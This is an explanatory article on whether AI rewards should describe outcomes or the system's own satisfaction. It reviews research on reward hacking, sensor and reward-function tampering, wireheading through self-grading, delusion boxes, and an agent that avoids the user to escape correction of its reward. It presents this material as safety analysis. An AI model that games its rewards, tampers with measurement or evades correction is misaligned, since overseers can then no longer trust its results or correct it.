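# Should an AI's reward describe outcomes or the system's own satisfaction?

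## What are the two ways of specifying a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward specification turns what happened into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high rewards become more frequent. A designer has to write that rule or train a substitute for it, and much of what the system later does depends on what the rule takes as input.

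A reward can be based on outcome features, which are measurable properties of the world or of the finished work, such as rooms cleaned, games won or software tests passed. It can also be a satisfaction signal, which depends on the system's own state or judgment, such as a drop in an internal need or the score the system gives its own work. "Satisfaction" here refers to the system's satisfaction, not the user's, and doesn't imply that the system feels anything.

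*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a survey of how machine learning systems cause accidents, uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as a running example. The designer of such a robot could give it one point for every floor tile that is clean at the end of a shift. The designer could instead build in a "need for cleanliness", a meter that rises over time and drops when the robot cleans, and reward the drop. Or the robot could grade its own shift from 0 to 1 and receive the grade as its reward. All three versions of the robot might clean the office equally well on the first day, but they differ in what else would earn them the same reward.

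### How a reward changes behaviour

The standard vocabulary comes from *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation. The cleaning robot's situation might consist of its position, battery charge and camera image, and its actions might be moving, mopping and recharging. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, so the "rule" is a very large set of numerical parameters that nobody wrote by hand.

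Rewards arrive step by step, but a designer rarely cares about a single step. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a tile that the robot will clean in ten steps adds about 0.35 of a point to the return, rather than the full point it would add with γ = 1. Because the return includes later rewards, it can be higher for a trip to the charger, which brings no immediate reward, than for cleaning one more tile and running out of battery. Both the world and the policy involve chance, so the training target is the expected return, an average over possible courses of events.

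One simple family of algorithms improves the policy by comparing the reward for each attempt with a running average of past rewards. If the reward is above the average, the algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make the actions just taken more probable. If the reward is below the average, the algorithm makes them less probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it flips the heater on and off at random. After many episodes it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, although nobody showed it the correct action.

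Language models fit the same scheme in a simplified form. The situation is the user's prompt, and the whole response counts as one action, which receives a single reward. In every version, the algorithm makes whatever behaviour preceded a high reward more probable, whether or not the designer intended that behaviour.

### Rewards on outcomes

The plainest reward over outcome features is a weighted sum:

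R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here s is the state of the world, φ(s) is a list of features measured in that state, and w is the list of weights the designer gives them. Suppose the cleaning robot gets +1 for each clean tile, −20 for each broken vase and −0.1 for each litre of bleach it uses. A shift that ends with 60 clean tiles, one broken vase and ten litres of bleach used scores 60 − 20 − 1 = 39. The weights determine how the features trade off against each other, so breaking one vase cancels the reward for twenty clean tiles.

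Published examples specify rewards in the same way. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in a goal area, so the weights are +1 and −1.

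A feature that the designer leaves out effectively has a weight of zero. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over vases, but the room also contains electrical sockets, walls and other things that a robot can ruin, and no list covers them all. A program also cannot observe the state of the world directly. It relies on cameras and counters, so "clean tiles" becomes, in practice, "tiles that look clean to the camera".

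### Learning the reward from comparisons

For many tasks, nobody can write the list. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to express a well-scrambled egg as a function of a robot's sensor readings. People can still recognise one and say which of two attempts went better. The paper's method trains a second network, called a reward model, on such comparisons and uses its predicted scores as the reward.

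Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts, and a standard algorithm trains it to increase the score predicted by the reward model. The software picks pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person, who marks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit all the comparisons so far. In the experiments, on Atari games and simulated robots, the clips lasted one to two seconds and a contractor typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, where the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

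The link between scores and comparisons is a formula. If the model gives attempt A the score r_A and attempt B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A clip that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, which rises to 88% for a lead of two points and more than 99% for a lead of five. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Because only the gap matters, adding a hundred points to every score changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and the researchers shifted the scores to an average of zero before training on them. They also assumed that a person answers at random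 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices probable. Lambert explains that the training penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model scored the winner two points above the loser, the penalty is 0.13. If it scored the winner two points below, the penalty is 2.13, and training then raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. With language models, the comparison is between two responses to one prompt, and the reward model is typically itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

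A reward model that predicts a human judge's approval belongs with outcome features, because that approval is a fact about people outside the system, not the system's own satisfaction. However, it measures somebody's judgement of the outcome, which may be mistaken. Amodei and colleagues would ideally reward their office-cleaning robot according to how happy the user would be after several hours of close inspection. Checking this every time is impractical, so the designer uses whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, or whether any dirt is visible. None of these is a state of the robot, though the simpler measures are easier to fool. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, describe a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to hold the object and would have won approval from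 a judge who saw only the camera image.

### Rewards on the system's own satisfaction

Satisfaction signals come in three forms, which behave quite differently.

One way is to reward the system for relieving an internal need. If nₜ is the level of the need at step t, the reward is the amount by which it falls, R = nₜ − nₜ₊₁. For example, if a cleaning robot's need for cleanliness is 7 and an hour of mopping lowers it to 4, the robot earns 3. The value of a clean tile therefore depends on the robot's recent history as well as on the tile. A robot whose need is already zero earns nothing for cleaning another tile, though it would still earn its point under a plain outcome reward.

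Another is the system's own verdict on its work. Africa and Ting set up the simplest case, in which a language model writes a response and gives it a grade g between 0 and 1, and the reward is R = g. The rule does not include the response's true quality. A variant computes the reward from the model's confidence instead of an explicit grade, for instance using the probability the model assigns to its own answer. For the cleaning robot, the grade would be the mark it gives itself on its shift report, and the confidence would be how certain its vision network is that the floor is clean.

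Finally, the system may take the reward signal itself as its goal, whatever produces it. Even if the designer's rule about tiles is impeccable, a robot that aims to raise the number in its reward register will clean only for as long as cleaning is the best available way to raise it. Few designers would choose this deliberately, but the usual formalism comes close to describing it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states the "reward hypothesis" that everything we mean by a goal can be understood as maximising the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". Taken literally, a received signal is something that happens to the receiver, and formal models of ideal planners show that it matters a great deal whether the planner maximises that signal or the cleanliness of the floor.

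A reward computed inside the machine can still describe outcomes. The same chapter observes that animals and robots presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but it still treats the computation as external to the agent, because it defines the task and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". A tile counter in the robot's chest meets this condition. So does a need meter that only real cleaning can lower, and such a meter indirectly measures the outcome. The self-grade does not meet the condition, because the system chooses the number.

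Some cases are borderline. The can-collecting robot loses points for a flat battery. Although the battery is part of the robot, the penalty describes an outcome, because anyone with a voltmeter could check the charge and someone has to rescue the robot. A reward model for a language model often starts as a copy of the model it will grade. It still rewards outcomes because training fits its scores to human comparisons and the model being graded can't set those scores directly.

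### What the reward encodes and what the policy pursues

A reward specification encodes a goal in the sense that it determines which courses of events score highest, but the trained policy may pursue something else. The training algorithm makes rewarded actions more probable and cannot check why the network chose them. Suppose the robot trains in an office with grey dirt and white tiles. One policy might steer towards clean floors, another towards white surfaces, and another towards whatever makes the counter rise. All three would clean the same tiles and collect the same reward. They would behave differently in an office with a filthy white carpet, or in one where the robot's arm could reach the counter.

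The textbook language makes the two ideas easy to confuse. According to *Introduction*, the agent's "sole objective is to maximize the total reward". This defines the problem that a learning algorithm has to solve. The chapter also explains that if low reward follows an action, the policy may change to select another action in that situation. This describes what actually happens to the policy, and it can be true even if the trained network represents nothing about reward.

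With either kind of reward, then, a system may learn a goal that differs from what the reward describes. Training on an outcome reward might produce reward-seeking, in which the system chooses its actions according to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever assigns the score, which could be a program, a person, a reward model or the system itself. A robot trained on its own marks might still clean conscientiously if the optimisation pressure (how hard training searches for high-scoring behaviour) was too weak to find the shortcut. Alignment researchers call the question of whether training rewards the right thing outer alignment, and the question of whether the learned model takes on the rewarded goal inner alignment. Everitt and colleagues analyse tampering only as an outer alignment question, and answering the inner one requires experiments on trained systems.

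### Reward hacking and its varieties

Reward hacking is the general term for scoring highly in a way that the designer did not intend. Amodei and colleagues illustrate most kinds of it with a cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it may make messes in order to clean them. A designer might reasonably reward it for using bleach, since a cleaner who works harder uses more, but the robot may then pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In both cases the count is accurate and the rule runs exactly as written, but the rule omits something that matters. Exploiting such an omission is called specification gaming.

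Reward tampering interferes with the reward process itself, and it has two targets. One is the inputs that the reward function receives. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes, for example, can close its eyes. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. Because a robot also changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head, they count an action as tampering only if it pushes the relation between the world and the sensor reading beyond the range of variation that the designer intended. Under this definition, taping a picture of a diamond to the lens is tampering, but looking the other way is not.

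The other target is the reward function. In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the reward weights for rocks and diamonds each have a square on the floor, and the agent switches a weight between −1 and +1 by stepping on its square. The designer wants only diamonds, but an agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both weights to +1 and then carry both rocks and diamonds to the goal area. Real software has similar weaknesses. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to write its own score. If people keep updating the reward function, the agent may also interfere with the updates, for example by avoiding the person who would make them.

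Wireheading is reward tampering in which the system drives up its own reward signal directly, as the cleaning robot would if it ran a lead to its reward register and held the value at maximum. Africa and Ting trace the term to experiments on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a review of later research, reports that Olds noticed a rat returning repeatedly to the spot in an open field where it had received electrical stimulation through an electrode in its brain. The experimenters built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and the rat worked for it energetically and persistently. *Dopamine and Beyond*, another review, reports that rats will pursue such stimulation in preference to food and water. The name suits the machine case because a rat's reward circuitry normally responds to food, and the electrode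 produces that response without the food.

Authors define reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading differently. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for all of these failures and "wireheading" for tampering with the physical implementation of the reward, such as the sensor that counts a score. Everitt and colleagues say that reward tampering excludes merely gaming a reward function, though they later describe corrupting the inputs as a special kind of gaming. They use "wireheading" for interference with the reward program or its output, while Africa and Ting use it for any manipulation of the measurement process. The robot that closes its eyes is therefore reward hacking according to Amodei and colleagues, input tampering according to Everitt and colleagues, and wireheading by Africa and Ting's definition.

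Self-grading is also hard to classify. When the robot writes a 1 on every shift report, it hasn't altered any code or blinded any sensor, and the reward process works just as the designer built it. Africa and Ting call this wireheading because the system controls the measurement. Someone who reserves "tampering" for interference with a working process could fairly call it specification gaming. Africa and Ting separate the two terms because gaming requires a better rule, while wireheading requires an arrangement in which the system has no control over its reward signal. By that criterion, "wireheading" is the right word here, since rewording the report form won't help while the robot still fills in the mark.

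## Why would a designer reward a system for its own satisfaction?

A reward has to guide a learner that does not yet know how to succeed, and even a perfect definition of success can fail to do this. If a cleaning robot earned a point only when the whole office was spotless, a robot that started with random movements would probably never earn one, and so would learn nothing. Designers sometimes choose a satisfaction signal for a simpler reason, as when they let a model grade itself because no answer key exists. But the strongest argument for such signals is that they can teach better than the designer's own objective.

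### The optimal-reward argument

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state this argument formally. They separate two functions that designers usually treat as one. The fitness function F scores an agent's whole life by the designer's standard, while the reward function r supplies the numbers that the agent learns from. The terms come from evolution, where fitness means reproductive success and the pleasure of eating is a reward. The optimal reward function is

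r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

R is the set of candidate reward functions, and h is the history of one lifetime in which the agent learns from r, in an environment drawn at random from those it might face. To find r*, the designer runs many fresh agents for each candidate, has them learn from it, and averages their fitness.

R, the set of candidate rewards, includes fitness itself, so the best reward in the set, r*, can never do worse than fitness. An agent with unlimited time, a full view of its surroundings and a sound learning algorithm would find the best policy from fitness alone, but an agent that lacks any of these may do better with a different reward.

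Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) had already demonstrated this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* with an agent that gets hungry and thirsty. The agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water is in another, and neither moves during the agent's life. Eating relieves hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, thirst has a one-in-ten chance of returning at each step, and the agent can't eat while thirsty. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't directly increase fitness.

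The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty, although thirst isn't part of the fitness function. With the paper's discount of 0.99, an agent that stays hungry and thirsty forever has a return of −5, while one that waits by the water and keeps drinking has a return of −1. The agent therefore has a reason to learn where the water is before it has connected drinking with eating. Eating is rewarded far more than either hungry state, so the agent also has a reason to leave the water.

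Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but then it ate too rarely. A satisfaction signal can therefore help a great deal if it is the right size, which in this experiment was found by an exhaustive search against the designer's objective.

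In a more extreme case from the 2010 paper, a simulated bird searches for a worm at the end of one of three corridors and can't see it until it is on the same square. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans with a learned model that ignores where it has recently been, so it keeps expecting worms where it found them before. When rewarded only for eating, it ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. When it moved randomly, it ate about 60. With the best reward function, it ate 409. Most of that function's weight was on a feature that describes the bird's own history rather than anything in the corridors. The feature equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place.

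Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. The advantage should therefore shrink as the agent improves. For example, a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would benefit less from a reward for novelty. Internal signals also don't always help. Metoyer (2026) found in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that a reward for relieving needs did not improve exploration compared with controls that had the same subgoal rewards.

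### Rewards relative to expectation

Human satisfaction depends on what people expected and what they hoped for, as well as on what they get. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether this could help a learner. Their reward function has three parts:

f = w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q) + w₃·(r − ρ)

The task reward is r. Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it just took, so the second part shrinks as the agent gets used to a good thing. The third part compares the task reward with an aspiration level, ρ. The designer sets ρ, whereas people may pick up their aspirations from their peers. The researchers left comparisons between agents for future work. They searched over 1,330 combinations of the weights, along with values of ρ, and averaged the results over 100 environments.

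In the first experiment, an agent on a seven-by-seven grid had 2,500 steps to find food and stay on it, earning one point per step there. Agents that learned only from the comparison with an aspiration of 0.9 averaged 2,097 points, while agents that learned from the task reward alone averaged 1,322.

The agent starts by valuing every square at zero. With the task reward alone, an empty square also gives zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer unvisited squares and wanders at random. Adding the aspiration makes the reward for an empty square −0.9 (before weighting), so the agent soon prefers squares it hasn't tried. When it reaches the food, it gets +0.1, which is enough to keep it there.

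Subtracting the same constant from every step doesn't change which behaviour earns the most over a life of fixed length. The two reward functions therefore set the same goal, and the extra 775 points come entirely from faster learning. This supports the optimal-reward argument, but it is weak evidence for satisfaction signals in particular, because a fixed aspiration only shifts the zero point of an outcome reward. The expectation term is a better example because it depends on what the agent has learned.

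That term helped when the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the agent earned 840 points with the task reward alone, 2,669 with the comparison alone, and 2,846 with comparison and expectation together. Dubey and colleagues explain the difference with a corridor of four squares. An agent that gets a full point at every step comes to value the food square at 100. With an aspiration of 0.95, the value settles at 5, and adding the expectation term lowers it to about 1. When the food disappears, the first agent must unlearn a very high estimate, so it keeps waiting at the empty square long after the others have left.

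The researchers treat the reward an agent receives as its happiness, though they acknowledge that this definition is very simple. By that definition, the faster learner is less happy. It earned 2,097 points over 2,500 steps, and subtracting 0.9 per step leaves −153 before weighting, while the slower agent's total is positive. The unhappiness can also bring no benefit. In a task with ten levers that gave almost equal rewards, agents with an aspiration of 3.5 earned 4,786 points in 5,000 pulls, while agents without one earned 4,792. The average pull gave slightly less than one point, so the agents with the aspiration fell short of it by about 2.5 points per pull on average.

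Aspirations that are too low cause a different problem. If ρ is −0.1, an empty square gives a reward of +0.1, so the agent will probably be satisfied to stay there and never find the food.

The size of the gains also depends on what the agent is compared with. The standard agents explored only by making occasional random moves. When the levers differed clearly, the agent with the best schedule of rising aspirations earned 4,796 points, against 4,384 for the standard agent. But a well-known algorithm that gives a bonus to rarely tried levers earned 4,876. A designer who can improve exploration directly may not need to change the reward.

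### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Curiosity rewards go further, because they can work without any task reward. In a common version, a second network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the reward is the size of its error:

R = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

When the agent enters an unfamiliar room, its predictions are poor, so the reward is high. As the network learns the room, the reward falls and other places become more attractive. A robot with this reward would explore a new building before anyone told it what to do there.

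In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including Atari games and Super Mario Bros. The agents did surprisingly well, and in many games satisfying their curiosity also raised the score, even though they never received the score as a reward. This is evidence that a signal computed from a system's own state can produce useful behaviour.

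The same researchers also showed how it fails by putting a television that showed random images in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. As Metoyer recounts, the television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still learned to reach the goal. Each channel change produced an image that the network couldn't have predicted, which earned the agent another reward, so it could keep collecting rewards indefinitely without getting any closer to the goal.

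Suppose a network has to predict a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, however long it trains. Its error for a room it can learn tends towards zero, so a reward for prediction error ends up favouring the coin.

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the prediction-error reward in 1991. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), he proposed a remedy the same year, which was to reward the decrease in error instead of the error itself. A coin flip then brings no reward, because the agent can't get better at predicting it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a modern version of this idea, called learning progress monitoring. Another remedy is to measure surprise only about things the agent can affect. This excludes a television playing on its own,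 but it fails once the agent has a remote control, because its actions then affect the random images.

### Butler's objection

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, made an argument in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) that applies to all these signals. He was attacking the view that people only ever desire their own pleasure. Eating pleases a hungry person, he argued, because hunger is already a desire for food, and someone who wanted nothing except pleasure would have no way of getting any. In premises, the argument runs:

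1. Satisfaction comes from getting something one desires.
2. If satisfaction were the only thing a person desired, getting it would require that the person had already got it.
3. So a person who desired nothing else could never be satisfied.
4. People are sometimes satisfied, so they desire something other than satisfaction.

For a machine, "desire" can be replaced with "standard of success". A satisfaction signal should be high when something has gone well. If the only test of that is the signal itself, every high value is correct and the signal provides no information. A useful signal needs a separate standard, which could come from the designer, training data or a search like the one that set the thirst penalty. Rewarding satisfaction therefore doesn't remove the need to define success.

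Butler's first premise is too strong as a claim about people. The smell of a flower can please someone who wasn't wanting anything. And even someone who first enjoyed food because of hunger may later eat only for the enjoyment. The second point also applies to machines. The argument shows what a reward specification has to contain, but not that a trained policy will pursue the standard rather than the signal. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on how AI systems that learn as brains do might acquire desires, suggests that a system could pursue both. In its account, unexpected rewards make whatever the system is thinking about more desirable. That will usually be food or friendship and only sometimes the reward itself, so a system would probably want reward to some extent, but not to the exclusion of everything else. The essay bases this on a theory of the brain, not on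 experiments with trained systems.

The argument works well for needs. When only real cleaning can lower a robot's need for cleanliness, the standard is an ordinary outcome feature. The thirsty agent relies on two such standards, since drinking defines relief and the fitness function determines how much relief is worth. The need is still useful, because rewarding the agent for relieving thirst helped it learn things that it learned badly when rewarded only for eating. Singh and colleagues can accept Butler's conclusion without giving up anything, since they already define the optimal reward in terms of fitness.

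A curiosity reward based on prediction error has a standard, even though no one tells the agent which places are worth visiting. The standard is whether the agent's prediction matches what the camera records next, and the designer chooses which observations count. So curiosity is not a counterexample to Butler's argument, but the argument shows only that a signal needs some standard, which may have nothing to do with any task. By the standard of prediction error, the noisy television is the best thing in the maze, and it is a distraction only to someone who wants the agent to reach the goal. Curiosity probably raised scores in so many Atari games because those games tend to reward players for reaching new places.

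The foraging bird's reward function put almost all of its weight on novelty, but it kept a small positive weight on eating. Without that weight, curiosity would still have led the bird to search the corridors just as thoroughly and find the worm, but the bird would have eaten it only when eating happened to be the more novel action.

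## What would an ideal planner do under each specification?

The thirsty agent and the foraging bird gained from extra rewards because they were limited learners. To find out which behaviour a reward specification favours in itself, theorists imagine an agent without such limits, called an ideal planner. It works out the likely consequences of every possible course of action and picks the one with the highest expected score. Nobody can build one, because there are far too many possible plans. But an ideal planner would find every loophole in its specification, including those that a weaker system would find only after many upgrades.

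### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave an ideal planner a way to deceive itself. Their agent is closely based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives more weight to simpler ones. They placed a device, which they called the delusion box, between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can leave the box alone and observe the world as it is, or program the box to replace each observation with whatever the agent chooses.

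Ring and Orseau compared four agents with different standards of success, and they argue that all but the knowledge-seeking agent will choose the box. The reinforcement-learning agent adds up the reward that arrives through its inputs, so it programs the box to show the maximum forever. The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a specified goal as quickly as possible, but it judges its success from its observations, and the box can immediately show it that the goal has been reached. The prediction-seeking agent scores when it correctly predicts its next observation, which is easy if the box shows the same thing at every step. The knowledge-seeking agent seeks observations that teach it about the world, and it learns nothing from a box that shows only what the agent put into it.

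The prediction-seeking agent is rewarded for correct predictions, so it ends up in front of a blank wall, which is easy to predict. The curious agent had the opposite reward, for prediction errors, and ended up watching an endless supply of random television images. The goal-seeking agent shows how designers can mistakenly think they have specified an outcome. If the program that checks whether the agent has reached the exit receives only observations, a picture of the exit satisfies it as well as the exit does.

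Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who proposed a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. He also doesn't consider the knowledge-seeking agent a general solution, because designers usually want an agent to do something other than learn.

A planner rewarded for its own satisfaction may not need a box. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay, classifies agents by what their utility depends on. It describes an agent's situation using four sets: environment states, observations, internal states and actions. A need for cleanliness belongs to the internal states. An ideal planner rewarded for lowering that need would look for the easiest way to do so, and cleaning is only one option. A self-grade is closer to an action because the agent outputs it directly. The best plan is therefore to output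 the top grade, as Africa and Ting prove for self-grading models.

### Utility over predicted outcomes

In Hibbard's remedy, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then computes its utility (the number it tries to maximise) from the state of the environment in that model, rather than from the observations. The agent still needs observations to keep the model accurate, but it no longer gains anything by making them look better.

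Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference in two formulas. B(s | a) is the probability, according to the agent, that action a leads to state s. B(r | s) is the probability that it will then observe reward r. The value of an action is

for a signal maximiser: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

for a utility agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

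The sums run over all possible states and, for the signal maximiser, over all possible rewards. The observed reward r doesn't appear in the utility agent's formula.

Suppose a chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and expects to win 60% of its games and lose the rest. Playing honestly is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to either agent. If the program abandons the game and fixes its sensor to always report a win, the signal maximiser values that plan at 1. The utility agent values it at 0, because the program hasn't won a game. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user the most pleasant delusions but cuts off all contact with the real world. A signal maximiser would enter the machine and a utility agent would refuse.

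This safety requires somebody to write u. That is straightforward for "the white king is in checkmate" but much harder for "people are happy", and the function has to take the agent's own representation of the world as its input. If that representation is a neural network's internal activity, the designer may not know which numbers stand for people. The agent also has to represent the world accurately. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note that defends Hibbard's approach, concedes this but replies that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For instance, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. The reply is fair but limited, because a model could be accurate about such objects and still be wrong about what the designer wanted.

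Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should learn the utility function instead. As Everitt and Hutter describe it, a value-learning agent assumes that a true utility function exists, treats its observations as evidence about that function, and tries to bring about states that the function rates highly. The designer no longer writes u but has to specify how observations bear on it, and a mistake there brings the original problem back. If a smile is evidence that the agent is doing well, a planner may prefer to manufacture smiles. Everitt and Hutter note that even agents that infer people's goals from their behaviour may have an incentive to alter their own sensory input so that the evidence points to goals that are easier to satisfy.

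### Learning from reward without wanting it

Everitt and Hutter's own proposal, value reinforcement learning, keeps the ordinary reward signal but uses it only as evidence. They imagine a principal, such as a chess referee, who looks at the true state and gives an honest reward, which a tampered sensor may change before the agent sees it.

The agent keeps two sets of beliefs. B, from the formulas above, predicts the reward the agent will observe. C assigns a probability to each candidate utility function, and so also predicts what an honest reward would be. Suppose the agent thinks two candidates are equally likely, and a state is worth 1 under one and 0 under the other. C then assigns a 50% probability to an honest reward of 1. If the sensor is honest, B assigns the same probability, and the state's expected value is 0.5.

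Now suppose the agent can jam the sensor at 1. It can predict that it will then observe a 1. If it naively treats that observation as evidence, it will conclude the state is worth 1, so jamming the sensor raises the expected value from 0.5 to 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as a signal maximiser would. Learning a utility function therefore doesn't prevent wireheading if the agent can choose its own evidence.

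Their solution is to allow only actions after which B and C agree about the reward in every state that might result. Jamming the sensor fails this test, since B says 100% and C says 50%. For any permitted action, they prove that the formula for its value reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

which again contains no r. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't expect in advance to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Deciding to look in the fridge tells you nothing about whether there is milk in it, while looking does. Taping a picture of milk over your eyes before you look is the sort of action that the rule forbids.

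The test compares two probabilities, so a designer doesn't have to list the ways to tamper with a sensor or find the agent's belief about its sensors inside a neural network. The test may also permit some actions that distort the reward, but these bring no advantage because the formula no longer includes the reward. The remaining difficulty is constructing C. The theorem assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor reports accurately, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee that. Their main analysis also covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

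### Causal diagrams of tampering

Everitt and colleagues later developed a more general method for determining whether an agent has an incentive to tamper. They draw the decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it maximises, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

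An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In a diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision through the event to a reward. If no such path exists, the agent has no instrumental goal to cause the event, however capable it is. A diagram can therefore rule out a reason to tamper, but a path doesn't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

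In the standard set-up, an action can affect the reward in two ways. It can change the state of the world, which is the path the designer has in mind, or it can change the program that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to change that program. One exception is an agent whose program already gives the maximum reward in every state, because it has nothing to gain from the change.

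Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem, in 2007, when he was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. He proposed that an agent should judge imagined futures with the reward function it has now. If θₜ stands for the reward function in force at step t, and k is the current step, the quantity to maximise changes

from R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₂) + R(s₃; θ₃) + …

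to R(s₁; θₖ) + R(s₂; θₖ) + R(s₃; θₖ) + …

A planner that scores futures with its current reward function assigns no value to a future in which that function has been changed to give a million points for doing nothing, because the current function gives no points for doing nothing. Everitt and colleagues call this approach current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function.

A question remains about legitimate changes to the reward function. In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent walks past them. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, because switching to diamonds would be bad by its present reward function. An agent that plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions has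 no reason to avoid or seek out the user. It walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

Which agent is better depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental damage to the reward function or about losing the power to correct it. The choice may also depend on the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a standard method that learns the value of the behaviour the agent will actually follow, naturally take changes to the reward function into account. Q-learning, which learns the value of the best possible behaviour, may ignore them.

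Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, for example, an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. The result for the agent that takes changes into account also assumes that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might alter the reward function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

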